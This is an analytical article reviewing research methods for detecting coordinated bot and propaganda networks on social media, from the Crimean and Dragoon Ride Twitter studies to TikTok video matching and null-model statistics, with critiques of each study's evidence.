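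*Q* = sum over all clusters of [*L*/*m* − (*d*/2*m*)²]

Here *m* is the number of ties in the network, *L* is the number inside a cluster, and *d* is the sum of the tie counts of the cluster's accounts. In the example, *m* is 7 and each group has *L* = 3 and *d* = 7, so *Q* is about 0.36. Treating all six accounts as one cluster gives a *Q* of 0. Agarwal and colleagues do not report the modularity of their division, so it is unclear how sharply the clusters were separated.

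The researchers found five clusters and describe three. One was a star, with a single account in the middle connected to 345 of the 588 accounts. They call that account's owner "real-person" to keep the person anonymous, and say the owner ran the website that all the tweets linked to.

The other two clusters, which the researchers call syndicates, had no central account. Their members were densely connected and followed one another back. Spammers use this arrangement, known as link farming, to gain followers quickly. Each account follows many others that reliably follow back, so all of them soon look popular. But the researchers acknowledge that ordinary users also follow people back to build an audience. Mutual following is therefore weak evidence of automation, and it doesn't show that the accounts agreed on what to post.

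Some accounts had ties to more than one cluster. The researchers call these accounts brokers and say they linked the two syndicates to each other and to the website's owner. The researchers infer from these links that there was a chain of command, in which the owner supplied the propaganda and the brokers coordinated its spread through their syndicates.

### Whether the star shows who fed the bots

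The researchers argue for this chain of command mainly on the grounds that syndicate members followed the owner, but the owner did not follow them. A follow puts one account's tweets in another's feed, but it doesn't show that the follower copied them, and accounts have little control over who follows them. A popular singer can also be at the centre of a star-shaped network without telling fans what to post.

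How the tweets were selected makes the star even less surprising. If the collection consisted of accounts that had linked to a particular website, we might expect many of them to follow the person who ran it, as regular readers of a blog follow its author.

One of the anomalies counts against the proposed chain. The identical tweets were not retweets, so the accounts were not simply passing on one another's posts. A program could have sent the same template directly to every account, without any follower ties. The follower network would then show how the accounts collected followers, but not how they received their instructions.

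The brokers add little evidence of coordination. The algorithm divided a connected network into clusters, so some accounts had to have ties across clusters, as they would in any connected network divided this way.

The order of the posts would be a better test. If the owner repeatedly posted first, then the brokers a few minutes later, then everyone else, the proposed structure would be much more plausible. Al-Khateeb and Agarwal state that the information came from the owner's account, but neither paper reports who posted first.

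The person at the centre of the star owned the website, which is better evidence than the star itself because the owner stood to gain from the extra visitors. But this also suggests that the motive might have been commercial. A spammer might copy news articles, advertise them under popular hashtags and exchange follows to earn money from advertisements. Al-Khateeb and Agarwal mention that the bots also spread information unrelated to the water crisis, as one would expect from a spammer who copied whatever was in the news.

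A propagandist might have used the same methods, so the tweets alone do not show whether the motive was political or commercial. The website's other articles could help distinguish the two. Consistent support for Russia would suggest a political motive, while a mixture of war news, football and celebrity gossip would suggest spam. Neither paper discusses the commercial explanation.

### The Dragoon Ride accounts

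The team's second case concerned Operation Dragoon Ride, in which a US Army convoy drove more than 1,100 miles across Eastern Europe, starting on 21 March 2015. Opponents promised large demonstrations under the slogan "Tanks? No Thanks!", but in the Czech Republic thousands of people welcomed the convoy. According to the study, bots urged people to protest and to commit violence against the convoy.

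This time the researchers started with 90 accounts they describe as bots known to have spread propaganda during the exercise. Seventeen were suspended, missing or private, which left 73. The word "known" overstates the evidence. The accounts came from Scraawl, a social media analysis tool, and the team was not independent of it. Slides from a talk by Agarwal (2015), *Understanding Sociotechnical Behaviors in Social Media*, list Scraawl under "Tools Developed". The study gives no error rate for the tool. The team also checked accounts by hand but did not publish the results.

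The data run from 8 May to 3 June, so collection began almost seven weeks after the exercise started. The accounts may have gained or lost many followers in the meantime. The network had 24,446 nodes, nearly all of them accounts that the 73 had some contact with. The two clusters found by Girvan-Newman clustering were the network's two disconnected parts, one of which contained only three accounts. In the larger part, the bots followed one another back, much like the Crimean syndicates, and there was no central account.

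No single account stood out, so the researchers looked for a small set of accounts that might be influential together. They used focal structure analysis, a method Agarwal helped develop. In the slides, Agarwal describes the goal as finding "a powerful set of individuals instead of a set of powerful individuals". The method has a splitting stage and a joining stage.

Focal structure analysis splits the network using the Louvain method, which starts with every account in its own group. The method then moves accounts into neighbouring groups wherever this raises modularity. Once no move helps, it treats each group as a single node and starts again. Focal structure analysis applies the Louvain method repeatedly to obtain small candidate sets.

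It then joins the candidates that are most alike, as measured by the Jaccard coefficient. For two sets *A* and *B*, this is the number of items in both divided by the number in either:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. The joining stops when the most similar pair scores below a chosen threshold. Because of this second stage, the final set can include accounts that are only loosely connected.

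The team had previously applied the method to blogs and news sites covering the conflict in Ukraine. The method identified a set of three sources: the British blogger Graham Phillips, the news agency ITAR-TASS and the state broadcaster Voice of Russia. RT, another Russian state outlet, was the most central site in that network but was not in the set.

In the Dragoon Ride follower network, the method returned only two bots. In the network of tweets, mentions and replies, it returned the same two bots and ten real people. The researchers call these ten people "potential seeders of information" because they communicated most with the bots.

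This is a weak reason to suspect somebody of supplying a botnet. Bots can mention journalists and politicians to attract attention, and some people reply to bots to argue with them. The study does not report which side started these exchanges. There were also few, since the whole dataset contained only 358 mention ties and 75 reply ties.

The study also states that the two bots had a "profound impact" on the spread of propaganda, but does not measure this. The researchers could have checked how far posts spread when the two bots shared them, or compared the two with randomly chosen pairs. An earlier test of focal structure analysis, on a 2013 Twitter campaign for Saudi women's right to drive, found that the sets of people the method identified interacted more than random sets did.

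### Two cases as evidence of evolution

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that propaganda botnets were evolving and had become "increasingly deceptive and well coordinated". They note that the leader of the Crimean network was easy to find, whereas the Dragoon Ride network required a more sophisticated method, focal structure analysis. But they do not report using this method on the Crimean bots, so it is unknown whether a similar hidden set existed there. The Dragoon Ride bots may also have been hard to trace to a leader because they had none, which would make their network simpler rather than more advanced.

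The difference could also come from how the researchers collected the accounts. In the Crimean case they appear to have gathered accounts that shared a link, which made the website's owner likely to be among them. In the other case they started with accounts that a tool had flagged as bots, so a human organiser could appear only as one of the thousands of contacts. Including those contacts also made the second network much larger, so it would have looked more complicated even if both sets of bots had worked the same way.

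The study also does not link the two sets of accounts to the same operator. Two unrelated groups could have built different kinds of network at any time, without either learning from the other. To show evolution, researchers would need to follow one operator's bots over time or use the same method to examine many botnets from each year. Large studies of Russian political bots in 2014 and 2015 offer a better basis for claims about change.

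The study's abstract also states that botnets were "extensively used" in both events and greatly increased the spread of propaganda. The 1,361 Crimean tweets average about 16 a day, and neither paper reports how many people saw them.

*Exploitation of Human Trust, Curiosity and Ignorance by Malware* (2020) cites the conclusion in a passage about botnets of infected computers. The original study examined only Twitter accounts and offers no evidence that anyone's computer was infected, but its abstract probably encouraged this reading by defining botnets as "networked computers" that run coordinated programs.

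## Turning shared actions into a coordination network

A coordination network links accounts through shared actions, whereas the Crimean study linked accounts that followed each other. It can therefore connect accounts that never followed, mentioned or answered each other. This helps identify operators who avoid direct contact between their accounts, but the researcher's choices about what counts as similar can change the result completely.

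### From posts to ties

Pacheco and colleagues described a general procedure for building these networks, and Mannocci and colleagues found much the same sequence in every network method they surveyed. In outline, the researcher does the following:

1. Guess what the suspected accounts would do together, such as promote one website.
2. Choose an action that would reveal it, such as posting the same link, hashtag, mention, text or image, or retweeting the same post.
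3. Choose a time window, the longest gap allowed between two matching actions.
4. Leave out accounts that acted too rarely to judge.
5. List which accounts used which items.
6. Join every two accounts that used the same item within the window, and give each tie a weight.
7. Drop the weak ties.
8. Find clusters among the accounts that remain.

Some studies don't use a time window or keep every tie between accounts. Studies most often use retweets and other reshares as the shared action, but researchers have also linked accounts that liked the same posts, followed the same people or reported the same user to the platform.

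Suppose that four new accounts post links during a protest:

| Account | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12:00 | 12:02 | |
| B | 12:01 | 12:03 | |
| C | 12:04 | | |
| D | | | 12:03 |

The simplest weight is the number of items that two accounts share. If *S*(*a*) is the set of items that account *a* posted, then

*w*(*a*, *b*) = |*S*(*a*) ∩ *S*(*b*)|

counting only items that both accounts posted within the window. With a window of five minutes, the tie AB has a weight of 2, AC and BC each have a weight of 1, and D has no ties. A threshold of 2 leaves only AB. A threshold of 1 would bring C into the cluster on the strength of a single link, and a threshold of 3 would leave nothing.

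A plain count treats all links alike, although sharing an obscure blog post is much more telling than sharing the day's main news story. It also favours busy accounts, since two people who each post 200 links a day will share some by accident. Many researchers therefore use cosine similarity with rare items weighted up. They turn each account into a list of numbers, one for each item:

*x*(*a*, *i*) = *n*(*a*, *i*) × ln(*N* / *Nᵢ*)

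Here *n*(*a*, *i*) is the number of times account *a* posted item *i*, *N* is the number of accounts, and *Nᵢ* is the number of accounts that posted the item. An item that everybody posted gets a weight of zero. The similarity of two accounts is then

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σᵢ *x*(*a*, *i*) *x*(*b*, *i*) / [√(Σᵢ *x*(*a*, *i*)²) × √(Σᵢ *x*(*b*, *i*)²)]

which runs from 0 for accounts with nothing in common to 1 for accounts that posted the same items in the same proportions. In the example, three of the four accounts posted link 1, so it gets a weight of ln(4/3), or 0.29. Link 2 gets 0.69. A and B score 1, while A and C score 0.38. If both links had counted equally, A and C would have scored 0.71.

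The weakness of this formula is that it doesn't account for the amount of evidence. If a fifth account had posted only link 1, it would score 1 with C, the same score that A and B have with each other, even though the fifth account and C share only the most popular link. Researchers therefore leave out accounts with few actions first.

### How the window changes the answer

With a window of one minute, A and B keep both of their matches and C drops out. With three minutes, B has a tie to C but A does not, because A posted link 1 four minutes before C. Now suppose that D comes home from work at six, reads the news and independently posts links 1 and 2. A window of a whole day gives D a tie of 2 to both A and B, so the threshold that had isolated A and B now groups D with them.

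Many studies simplify the matching by dividing time into fixed blocks and comparing only posts in the same block. Whether two accounts stay connected can then depend on when the blocks start. If five-minute blocks start at 11:58 and 12:03, A's post of link 2 falls in one block and B's in the next, so their tie drops to 1 and the threshold removes it. Blocks starting at 12:00 would have kept the tie.

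*A Synchronized Action Framework for Detection of Coordination on Social Media* (Magelinski, Ng and Carley, 2022), the journal version of a study of the Reopen America protests, estimated that fixed blocks miss half of all matches if posts arrive evenly over time. Two posts *d* minutes apart fall into different blocks of *Z* minutes with probability *d*/*Z*, which averages one half over all gaps from 0 to *Z*. Tightly coordinated posts are missed much less often. Posts ten seconds apart fall into different five-minute blocks only about 3% of the time, so fixed blocks are a minor problem when looking for a crude botnet.

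Magelinski and colleagues avoided the problem by sliding the window along the posts. Comparing every pair of tweets would take too long, so they first grouped the tweets by item and compared only those within a group. Building three networks from 3.6 million accounts this way took 39 seconds. They also limited the influence of spammers. If one account uses a hashtag twice in a window and another uses it 100 times, their tie should grow by 2, not by 200, the number of possible pairings.

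Mannocci and colleagues surveyed studies whose time windows range from one second to 11 days. They advise short windows for inauthentic campaigns, which tend to be highly synchronised, and longer ones for people who coordinate more loosely.

Weber and Neumann (2020), in *Who's in the Gang?*, measured how much this choice matters. They collected 115,913 tweets from 20,563 accounts around a regional Australian election in March 2018 and looked for groups that boosted the same tweets by retweeting them. Earlier research had found that 75% of retweets come within six hours, so they reasoned that anyone trying to make a tweet stand out would have to act much faster. They tried four windows:

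| Window | Accounts found | Also found with the 15-minute window |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 633 | 633 |
| 1 hour | 619 | 218 |
| 6 hours | 503 | 93 |
| 1 day | 815 | 100 |

The longest window found only 100 of the 633 that the shortest one found, even though posts 15 minutes apart are also less than a day apart. The method keeps ties that are heavy compared with the rest of the network, and a longer window makes other ties heavier. A newsroom that posts steadily all day can therefore displace a group that acted together for ten minutes. This means a list of coordinated accounts can change a lot with the choice of window.

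Weber and Neumann (2021), in *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media*, added a way to favour accounts that keep acting alike. They carry ties over from earlier windows but shrink them by a factor α for each window that has passed:

*W* = *w*₀ + α*w*₁ + α²*w*₂ + …

where *w*₀ is the tie in the current window, *w*₁ the tie in the one before, and so on. If α is 0.5, two accounts with a tie of 4 in each of the last three windows get 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. Two accounts that acted alike only in the current window get 4.

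### Which ties and clusters to keep

The clustering method can change the results even more than the time window. Weber and Neumann compared their method with two others on the same retweets, using the same 15-minute window. Theirs found 633 accounts in 167 groups. A nearest-neighbour method found 1,041 accounts, all in one group, and a simple threshold found 85 accounts in 31 groups. Their method and the threshold had only 36 accounts in common.

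Their method is a simplified form of focal structure analysis, which Agarwal and colleagues had used on the Dragoon Ride accounts. It splits the network with the Louvain method, takes the heaviest tie in each part, and keeps adding the heaviest tie connected to the growing group. It stops when the group's average tie weight would fall below the average for the whole network. A second rule stops it if one new tie cuts the group's average to less than 30% of its previous value, but this rule can never apply because adding a single tie cannot cut an average by more than half.

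Researchers also have to decide how heavy a tie must be to count, and they usually choose this threshold arbitrarily, according to Mannocci and colleagues. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues, 2025), a study of five kinds of shared action around the 2019 British general election, set thresholds that would leave up to 20,000 accounts in each network, partly to keep the computing manageable. The cut-offs were 26 for shared retweets, 48 for shared mentions and only 3 for shared web domains. These numbers reflect how often people on Twitter did each thing during the campaign, not the point at which independent behaviour turns into coordination.

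One way around this is to raise the threshold step by step and see which clusters remain. Another is to keep only ties too strong to be explained by chance, which requires estimating how much similarity would occur by chance.

### Five kinds of shared behaviour

Pacheco and colleagues tried their procedure on five Twitter collections, with a different kind of evidence in each:

| Collection | What the accounts shared | Minimum activity | Ties kept |
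|---|---|---|---|
| Log of Botometer requests | A user name, at different times | 10 log entries | All |
| Hong Kong protests | Matching images | 5 tweets with images | Top 1% |
| 2018 US midterms | An identical sequence of hashtags in a day | 5 tweets and 5 hashtags a day | All |
| White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer organisation | Retweets of the same posts | 10 retweets | Top 0.5% |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Posts in the same half-hours | 8 posts | Top 0.5% |

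The Hong Kong case study covers 31,772 tweets with images, collected under a couple of dozen protest hashtags in six languages. It excludes retweets because they would have produced trivial copies. The paper's text places the protests in 2019, but a table dates the data to August and September 2018, presumably a misprint.

Twitter gives every uploaded picture a new address, so copies of a picture do not share a link. The researchers instead measured the distribution of red, green and blue in each picture, using 128 levels per colour, and treated pictures with the same 384 numbers as one item. This matched copies cropped or brightened slightly. One picture supporting the protests had 59 such copies, and one opposing them had 61.

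They then compared the accounts' sets of pictures with the Jaccard coefficient and kept the strongest 1% of ties. This left 315 of the 2,945 accounts, in three clusters, one supporting the protests and two opposing them. The opponents' pictures had Chinese text and the supporters' had English text, so the two sides seem to have been addressing different audiences.

The accounts in these clusters shared the same pictures far more than other accounts did. An operator with 100 fake accounts would produce this pattern, but so would a protest group that publishes posters for its supporters to repost. The top-1% rule, like Cinelli and colleagues' rule, also keeps some ties in any dataset, even one without coordination. The Hong Kong result is therefore a good reason to examine the 315 accounts, but it doesn't reliably show how much of the debate somebody had organised.

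Shared user names are harder to explain innocently, because a Twitter account must give up a name before another can take it. Pacheco and colleagues found 7,879 accounts that had shared names. Six accounts rotated seven names among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and appeared to be raising money from both sides. In March 2017, 23 accounts took the name @GullyMN49 within five days. The name had been in the news two years earlier over an offensive tweet about President Obama.

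Even here, a tie can be misleading. Some clusters were stars in which a central account took over names from other accounts and later gave them back. The researchers suspect that the central accounts were holding the names for ransom. If so, these ties connect thieves to their victims, and labelling the whole cluster "coordinated accounts" would wrongly accuse the victims.

In the cryptocurrency case, the shared action was too general. The researchers were looking for "pump and dump" schemes, in which fraudsters talk up a cheap coin and sell it once the price has risen. They matched accounts only by when they posted, and many of the matching tweets had nothing to do with cryptocurrency. Several dense clusters were spam or advertising accounts, which were probably coordinated, but not to run pump and dump schemes.

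Matching hashtag sequences was more specific but still flagged a mix of accounts. The 1,809 accounts flagged around the midterms included some linked to the "Backfire Trump" app, a pair promoting an online casino, and a pair sharing a list of candidates endorsed by an animal-welfare group.

### Combining several actions

Magelinski and colleagues noticed that some accounts strongly connected by hashtags were tweeting opposing views. Their Synchronized Action Framework therefore builds separate networks for hashtags, links and mentions, then clusters all three together. A campaign in which some accounts push a hashtag and others push a link can still be identified as one group, whereas analyzing each action separately might split it in two.

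The researchers also tried compound actions, in which two accounts must match on two things in the same tweet, such as a link and a mention. Using that pair, they found the Mexican plastics petition, whose supporters posted its link and mentioned senators. Using a hashtag and a mention, they found the Indian tax inspectors, who were addressing the prime minister. Both campaigns were in the data only because the petitioners and inspectors used words the researchers had searched for, such as "reopen" and "liberate".

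Keeping the three actions separate showed how accounts in the cluster differed. The 7News accounts matched on all three, and twelve of them posted one story about ski resorts a total of 180 times, all with the same timestamp. An account from a different broadcaster, Sky News Australia, was linked to the cluster only by hashtags, probably because it was using 7News's hashtag to reach more people.

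Magelinski and colleagues treat these finds as validation because the accounts were visibly coordinated. The finds show that the framework can detect open campaigns, but not how often it would be wrong about covert ones. The researchers had no labelled accounts with which to measure that error rate.

Their examples from the protests suggest that errors could be common. Among the tweets they list as synchronised by mentions, one complained that New Jersey's governor had no plan to reopen, and another, posted four seconds later, warned that deaths would rise sharply as states reopened. The two users disagreed, but both had mentioned Donald Trump, as a great many people were doing at any moment in May 2020.

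A single type of action can mislead. Requiring accounts to match on every type might produce few false accusations, but it can miss almost an entire operation. Mannocci and colleagues tested this requirement on their election data, using retweets, replies, mentions, hashtags and links. They first removed the main election hashtags, which would have linked almost every account. After filtering, 39,646 accounts had at least one kind of tie, but only 257 had all five kinds to the same partner. In a second dataset, which included 3,293 accounts from a Russian information operation, only six of 6,921 accounts met the requirement.

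Merging the networks into one discards the information about which action created each tie. The Combined Synchronization Index, which researchers have applied to French protest data, also reduces several actions to one number. Mannocci and colleagues prefer an algorithm that clusters all the networks together and gives a small bonus for putting an account in the same cluster in each network. A cluster can then span several actions without every member performing all of them.

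They report that this kept nearly all the groups found from single actions and added others. But nobody knows which accounts in the British data were really coordinating, so some of the added groups may be mistakes.

Their comparison of the five actions is useful regardless of the algorithm. In the British data, retweets and mentions produced the most similar groups, but their similarity score was only 0.38, where 1 means identical groupings. Replies produced the most distinctive groups. A study that uses only retweets, as many do, may therefore find quite different groups from one that uses replies.

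### Matching videos on TikTok

Deciding whether two accounts shared the same content is much harder on TikTok than checking for identical links on Twitter, because TikTok users constantly copy, trim and comment on one another's videos. In *Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms*, Wohlert, Vega and colleagues (2025) studied 24,463 TikTok posts from the two weeks before the European Parliament election of June 2024, each with a hashtag associated with a German political party.

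The researchers built seven networks. Four linked videos with exactly the same hashtag sequence, description, link or TikTok music identifier. For two others, they compared speech transcripts by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other, and linked videos if their transcripts were nearly the same or one transcript contained the other. For the last, they took one frame every three seconds and reduced it to a short code that changes little after minor edits. Two videos matched if every frame of the shorter one had a near-identical frame in the longer one.

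Two people judged 20 pairs of videos to set the cut-offs for speech and pictures. The speech cut-offs classified every pair correctly, but 20 pairs are very few for a collection of this size. TikTok also supplied transcripts for only 5,690 of the videos.

The researchers found the most suspicious group through shared descriptions. Its accounts typically had a woman's first name followed by numbers, and they posted clips from talk shows and news programmes with slanted captions. Some also posted personal videos, but the same person appeared on several accounts. Most had been active only around the election. These details are evidence that one person or team was behind several accounts, and they are much more convincing than a cluster alone.

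Music had the opposite result. About half of the accounts used the same music as another account, at least partly because TikTok suggests popular tracks to people as they post. One large cluster formed around "L'amour toujours", a song popular with the German far right that had just caused a national scandal after people filmed themselves singing racist words to it. A smaller cluster used left-wing songs. Wohlert and colleagues saw no clear signs of automation in the right-wing group and thought it more likely that the song united supporters.

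The other networks had false matches too. Some videos matched because they contained long stretches of black screen, and some accounts used a party's hashtag to attack the party. TikTok also has a "stitch" feature that lets users add a response to someone else's clip, so two videos with the same opening may come from users who disagree with each other.

Wohlert and colleagues found that repetition was more informative than timing. Time windows of one, two and five minutes broke up groups whose members posted similar material over a longer period. Requiring ten matches worked better for descriptions and hashtag sequences. But the researchers judged each filter by whether it produced coherent groups with similar content and account names, which favours filters whose results match their existing idea of a coordinated group.

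### Whether synchronisation protects protesters

Magelinski and colleagues searched only for tightly synchronised actions because they feared that police could use a broader detector to find protest organisers. Greater accuracy would make this problem worse, whereas most worries about detectors concern their mistakes. They also call for consistent public rules, human review and a right of appeal.

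Their detector flagged genuine campaigners, and it would have flagged them even with a window of one second. Two supporters of the Mexican petition posted the same text in the same second, as did two accounts in the tax inspectors' campaign. Some of these people may have used scheduling software or a tool supplied by the campaign, but they were campaigning openly for a cause.

The framework also picked out a few highly connected accounts in the middle of the Mexican network, which Magelinski and colleagues identify as key leaders in promoting the petition against plastic. These leaders are unlikely to be arrested over such a petition, but a police force that ran the same analysis on an anti-government petition would get a list of the people leading it, which is what the researchers fear.

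Two versions of the study also give conflicting reasons for the five-minute window. The 2021 version says it targets automated accounts, since real people find it very difficult to synchronise their actions. The journal version says that five minutes is long enough for people to synchronise without direct automation. If so, a group of activists who agree to post at noon can do it too, and the window can't distinguish them from automated accounts.

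Longer windows require many more comparisons, so Magelinski and colleagues argue that the short timescale is built into the method. This limit offers little protection, because a government could easily afford the extra computing. A day is 288 times as long as five minutes. If the work grows in proportion to the window, their 39-second calculation would take about three hours, although the resulting network would also need much more memory.

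The narrow window reduces the harm that well-meaning researchers might do by accident, because it ignores most ordinary protesters who merely post about the same march on the same day. But it could also miss covert groups like the one on TikTok, which may repeat the same material over days without ever posting within minutes of each other. And someone who wants to find protesters can just change the setting. Human review and appeals are also limited, because they can help a user whose account a platform has wrongly suspended, but not an organiser whom the police have correctly identified.

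## Why groups are easier to detect, and when similarity is only chance

The most direct argument for examining groups before single accounts is in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, a 2020 review by Stefano Cresci, who co-wrote the 2017 spambot study. Cresci argues that because a single operator controls the accounts in a botnet and gives them a common goal, botnets "leave behind more traces of their automation and coordination" than a sophisticated bot working alone. He also classified 236 detectors published since 2010 and found that in 2018 new group detectors outnumbered new single-account detectors for the first time.

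The argument has four premises:

1. Operators reuse scripts, content and schedules.
2. Each additional account adds data.
3. Comparisons multiply faster than accounts. A set of *n* accounts contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 accounts allow 45 comparisons and 100 accounts allow 4,950.
4. Many weak signs add up to strong evidence.

### Why operators leave traces

Reusing content saves work, even when people run the accounts by hand. Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, studied hidden campaigns whose participants pose as ordinary citizens. The organiser of such a campaign wants varied and convincing characters but can't easily check how much effort the hired workers put into each one. The workers mostly want to get through their shift, so they copy and paste.

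To test this, Schoch and colleagues looked for accounts that posted the same text within a minute of each other, or that retweeted the same post within a minute of each other at least ten times. In the 33 campaigns with at least 50,000 tweets, this method found an average of 74% of the accounts. Nearly all the campaigns came from Twitter's own disclosures, so the result may partly reflect how Twitter had caught them. However, a South Korean secret service campaign, whose account names came from agents' laptops instead, showed similar patterns.

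A group of accounts provides more data than a single account. Most accounts in the Crimean study posted too few tweets to judge alone, but together they posted 1,361 that could be compared. Da San Martino and colleagues write that larger groups also give learning algorithms more data to learn from.

Weak signs of coordination can become strong evidence when added up over many pairs of accounts. Suppose each pair gets a similarity score, which averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1 among independent accounts, and averages 0.3 within a botnet. One score of 0.3 is almost no evidence of coordination. But the total over *m* pairs rises in proportion to *m*, while its random variation rises only with √*m*. The total is about 2 standard deviations above chance for the 45 pairs among ten bots, and about 21 for the 4,950 pairs among 100 bots.

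This calculation assumes that the scores are independent and that the researcher knows which accounts' scores to add up. When studying a protest, the researcher doesn't know whether the scores are independent or which accounts to include.

### Coordination traces are not automation traces

Cresci mentions automation and coordination together, but the argument directly supports only the claim about coordination. Comparing accounts shows whether they act alike, not whether software is the reason. The campaigns that Schoch and colleagues studied left strong traces of coordination even though many of their operators were people, who posted mostly during office hours and less on days off.

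A group can provide better evidence of automation than a single account, if the researcher looks for automation separately. Ten posts from one account reveal little about its schedule. But if most of the 1,000 posts from a hundred such accounts came exactly on the minute, a scheduling program would be the obvious explanation, though real campaigners use these programs too.

The argument also doesn't establish deception. According to Cresci's review, telling authentic from inauthentic coordination by computer was an unsolved problem. Schoch and colleagues found some encouraging evidence when they also tested a German campaign urging people to get vaccinated under the hashtag #allesindenArm. Its participants matched one another about as rarely as randomly chosen users did. But they wrote personal messages, whereas supporters of the Mexican plastics petition posted a prepared text. The German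 result is therefore weak evidence about protests that hand out ready-made posts.

### Five billion pairs

The growth in comparisons also creates more opportunities for coincidence. Suppose that two unrelated accounts share a given link by chance with a probability of 0.01. If matches are independent, the probability that they share five particular links is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. That sounds like proof of coordination. But 100,000 accounts form about 5 billion pairs, so the expected number of unrelated pairs that share all five links is

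5 × 10⁹ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 0.5

If the links concern breaking news and the probability rises to 0.1, five matches have a probability of 10⁻⁵, and about 50,000 unrelated pairs should share all five links. Researchers also rarely choose the five links in advance. If sharing any five of 20 links is enough to flag a pair, even the original probability of 0.01 produces about 6,800 false pairs.

Looking for clusters instead of pairs seems to solve this. In the breaking-news case, if the pairs were also independent of one another, we would expect only about 0.17 trios in which all three pairs match, and a cluster of ten accounts would be essentially impossible.

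But real matches are not independent, so their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. If five links belong to one news story, two people who both share the first will probably share the rest. In the extreme case, the first match guarantees the other four, so the probability of five matches is 0.01 instead of 10⁻¹⁰. That would produce 50 million false pairs.

Shared interests are a worse problem because they concentrate false matches in the same accounts. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 people follow one protest page, and any two of them both post a given link from it with a probability of 0.5. Nobody else posts those links. Averaged over all pairs, the probability of a match is only about 0.00005. Yet about 15,600 pairs of followers would have five matches, and a typical follower would have ties to 31 others. The researcher would find a large, dense cluster of people who had not coordinated.

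The number of accounts in a collection also affects the reported error rate. In the Russian campaign aimed at the United States, Schoch and colleagues detected more than 80% of the campaign's accounts and wrongly flagged only about 1% of ordinary users. But they compared those users only with one another, in a sample the same size as the campaign. In a protest with 100,000 participants, each person could match many more strangers by chance, so the error rate would probably be higher.

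### Correcting for many tests

A p-value is the probability of seeing a match at least as strong as the one observed if only chance is at work. A common cut-off is 0.05. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to adjust for many tests, divides the cut-off by the number of tests. With 5 billion pairs, the cut-off becomes 10⁻¹¹, and the five matches that each had a probability of 0.01 no longer qualify.

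*Towards Statistical Foundations for Detecting Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on Facebook* (Broniatowski, 2021) applied a refined version of this correction to pages and groups that shared the same links. The study also derived its time window from data. Gaps between successive shares of a link included a fast component averaging about 14 seconds and a slower one averaging about 40 seconds. A gap of up to 25 seconds was more likely to come from the fast component. Broniatowski kept a tie between a pair only if, after correction, their gaps fitted the fast component significantly better than the slower one.

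This controls for luck, but it assumes that fast sharing is coordinated and slow sharing isn't. A link shared 3,000 times in a day has an average gap of 29 seconds between shares, even if every person acts alone. The most connected accounts included families of local news pages, such as The Jackson Times and The Manchester Times, and several groups devoted to videos of people popping pimples. The news pages probably shared a source, but nothing suggests they were a covert operation.

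A result can also be statistically significant but unimportant. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026), a study of Chinese-language activity on Japanese-language X, looked for outside accounts that boosted a coordinated group. Other accounts directed 1.83% of their reposts at the group. An account that directed 2.3% of its 10,000 reposts at the group would be significantly above that rate, even though nearly all its reposts went elsewhere. Besides statistical significance, the study therefore required at least half of an account's actions of a given type to target the group.

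### Null models and control accounts

Corrections for many tests are only as accurate as the estimate of chance similarity they rely on. That estimate comes from a null model, which is used to calculate how much accounts would match if they acted independently. Researchers commonly build one by shuffling the data, and the parts they leave unshuffled affect how much similarity is attributed to chance.

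Researchers can compare suspected accounts with those of real people. In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) re-examined a claim that thirteen states had coordinated their information operations with one another. Networks of the operations' accounts seemed to support the claim. For example, accounts from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates appeared connected to accounts from Qatar.

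Pantè and colleagues then added, as controls, ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. They ran 197 comparisons and found no statistically significant sign of coordination between states. The apparent link with Qatar had looked suspicious by itself, but it was not unusual compared with the behaviour of ordinary users (p = 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies). These results don't prove that the states never cooperated, and the researchers acknowledge that choosing controls by hashtag can make the comparison too broad or too narrow.

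*A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, October 2026) uses shuffling to allow for similarity that arises innocently because accounts are busy or items are popular. The method treats retweets, hashtags and links separately. It first drops accounts with fewer than ten relevant posts, then items used by fewer than ten accounts, then accounts left with fewer than ten different items. It then measures the cosine similarity of each remaining pair of accounts, giving more weight to rare items.

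To see what chance would produce, imagine a table with an account and an item in each row. Shuffling the item column gives every account a random set of items. Each account keeps its number of posts and each item keeps its popularity, but any arrangement between accounts disappears. Silva and colleagues approximate this by drawing 100,000 random similarities for each combination of activity levels. If β of the *B* random values are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

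*p* = (1 + β) / (1 + *B*)

In a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had nearly the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74. The less active pair had a p-value below 0.01, while the more active pair had one above 0.9 and was less similar than chance would predict. The typical chance similarity was about 0.2 among accounts with ten hashtag uses each and above 0.9 among those with 500. A fixed similarity threshold would therefore flag many people just for posting a lot.

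Silva and colleagues then combined the p-values from retweets, hashtags and links for each pair of accounts, either by keeping the lowest or by multiplying them. They also tried several ways of turning the pairs' results into a score for each account. Multiplying at both stages did best on average.

Multiplying p-values can exaggerate the evidence, however. Three p-values of 0.2 multiply to 0.008, but three independent tests would give a product that low by chance about 14% of the time. Accounts with more partners also tend to look more suspicious simply because more p-values are multiplied. The researchers say that their final scores are not calibrated p-values. Investigators can use the scores to rank accounts for investigation, but a score of 0.001 doesn't mean an account has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being innocent.

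Across nine information operations labelled by Twitter, the method's average AUC was about 0.75, which means that it ranked an operation's account as more suspicious than an ordinary one about three-quarters of the time. Results ranged from almost perfect for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for one called Iran 6. A score below 0.5 means that ordinary users usually looked more suspicious than the operation's accounts.

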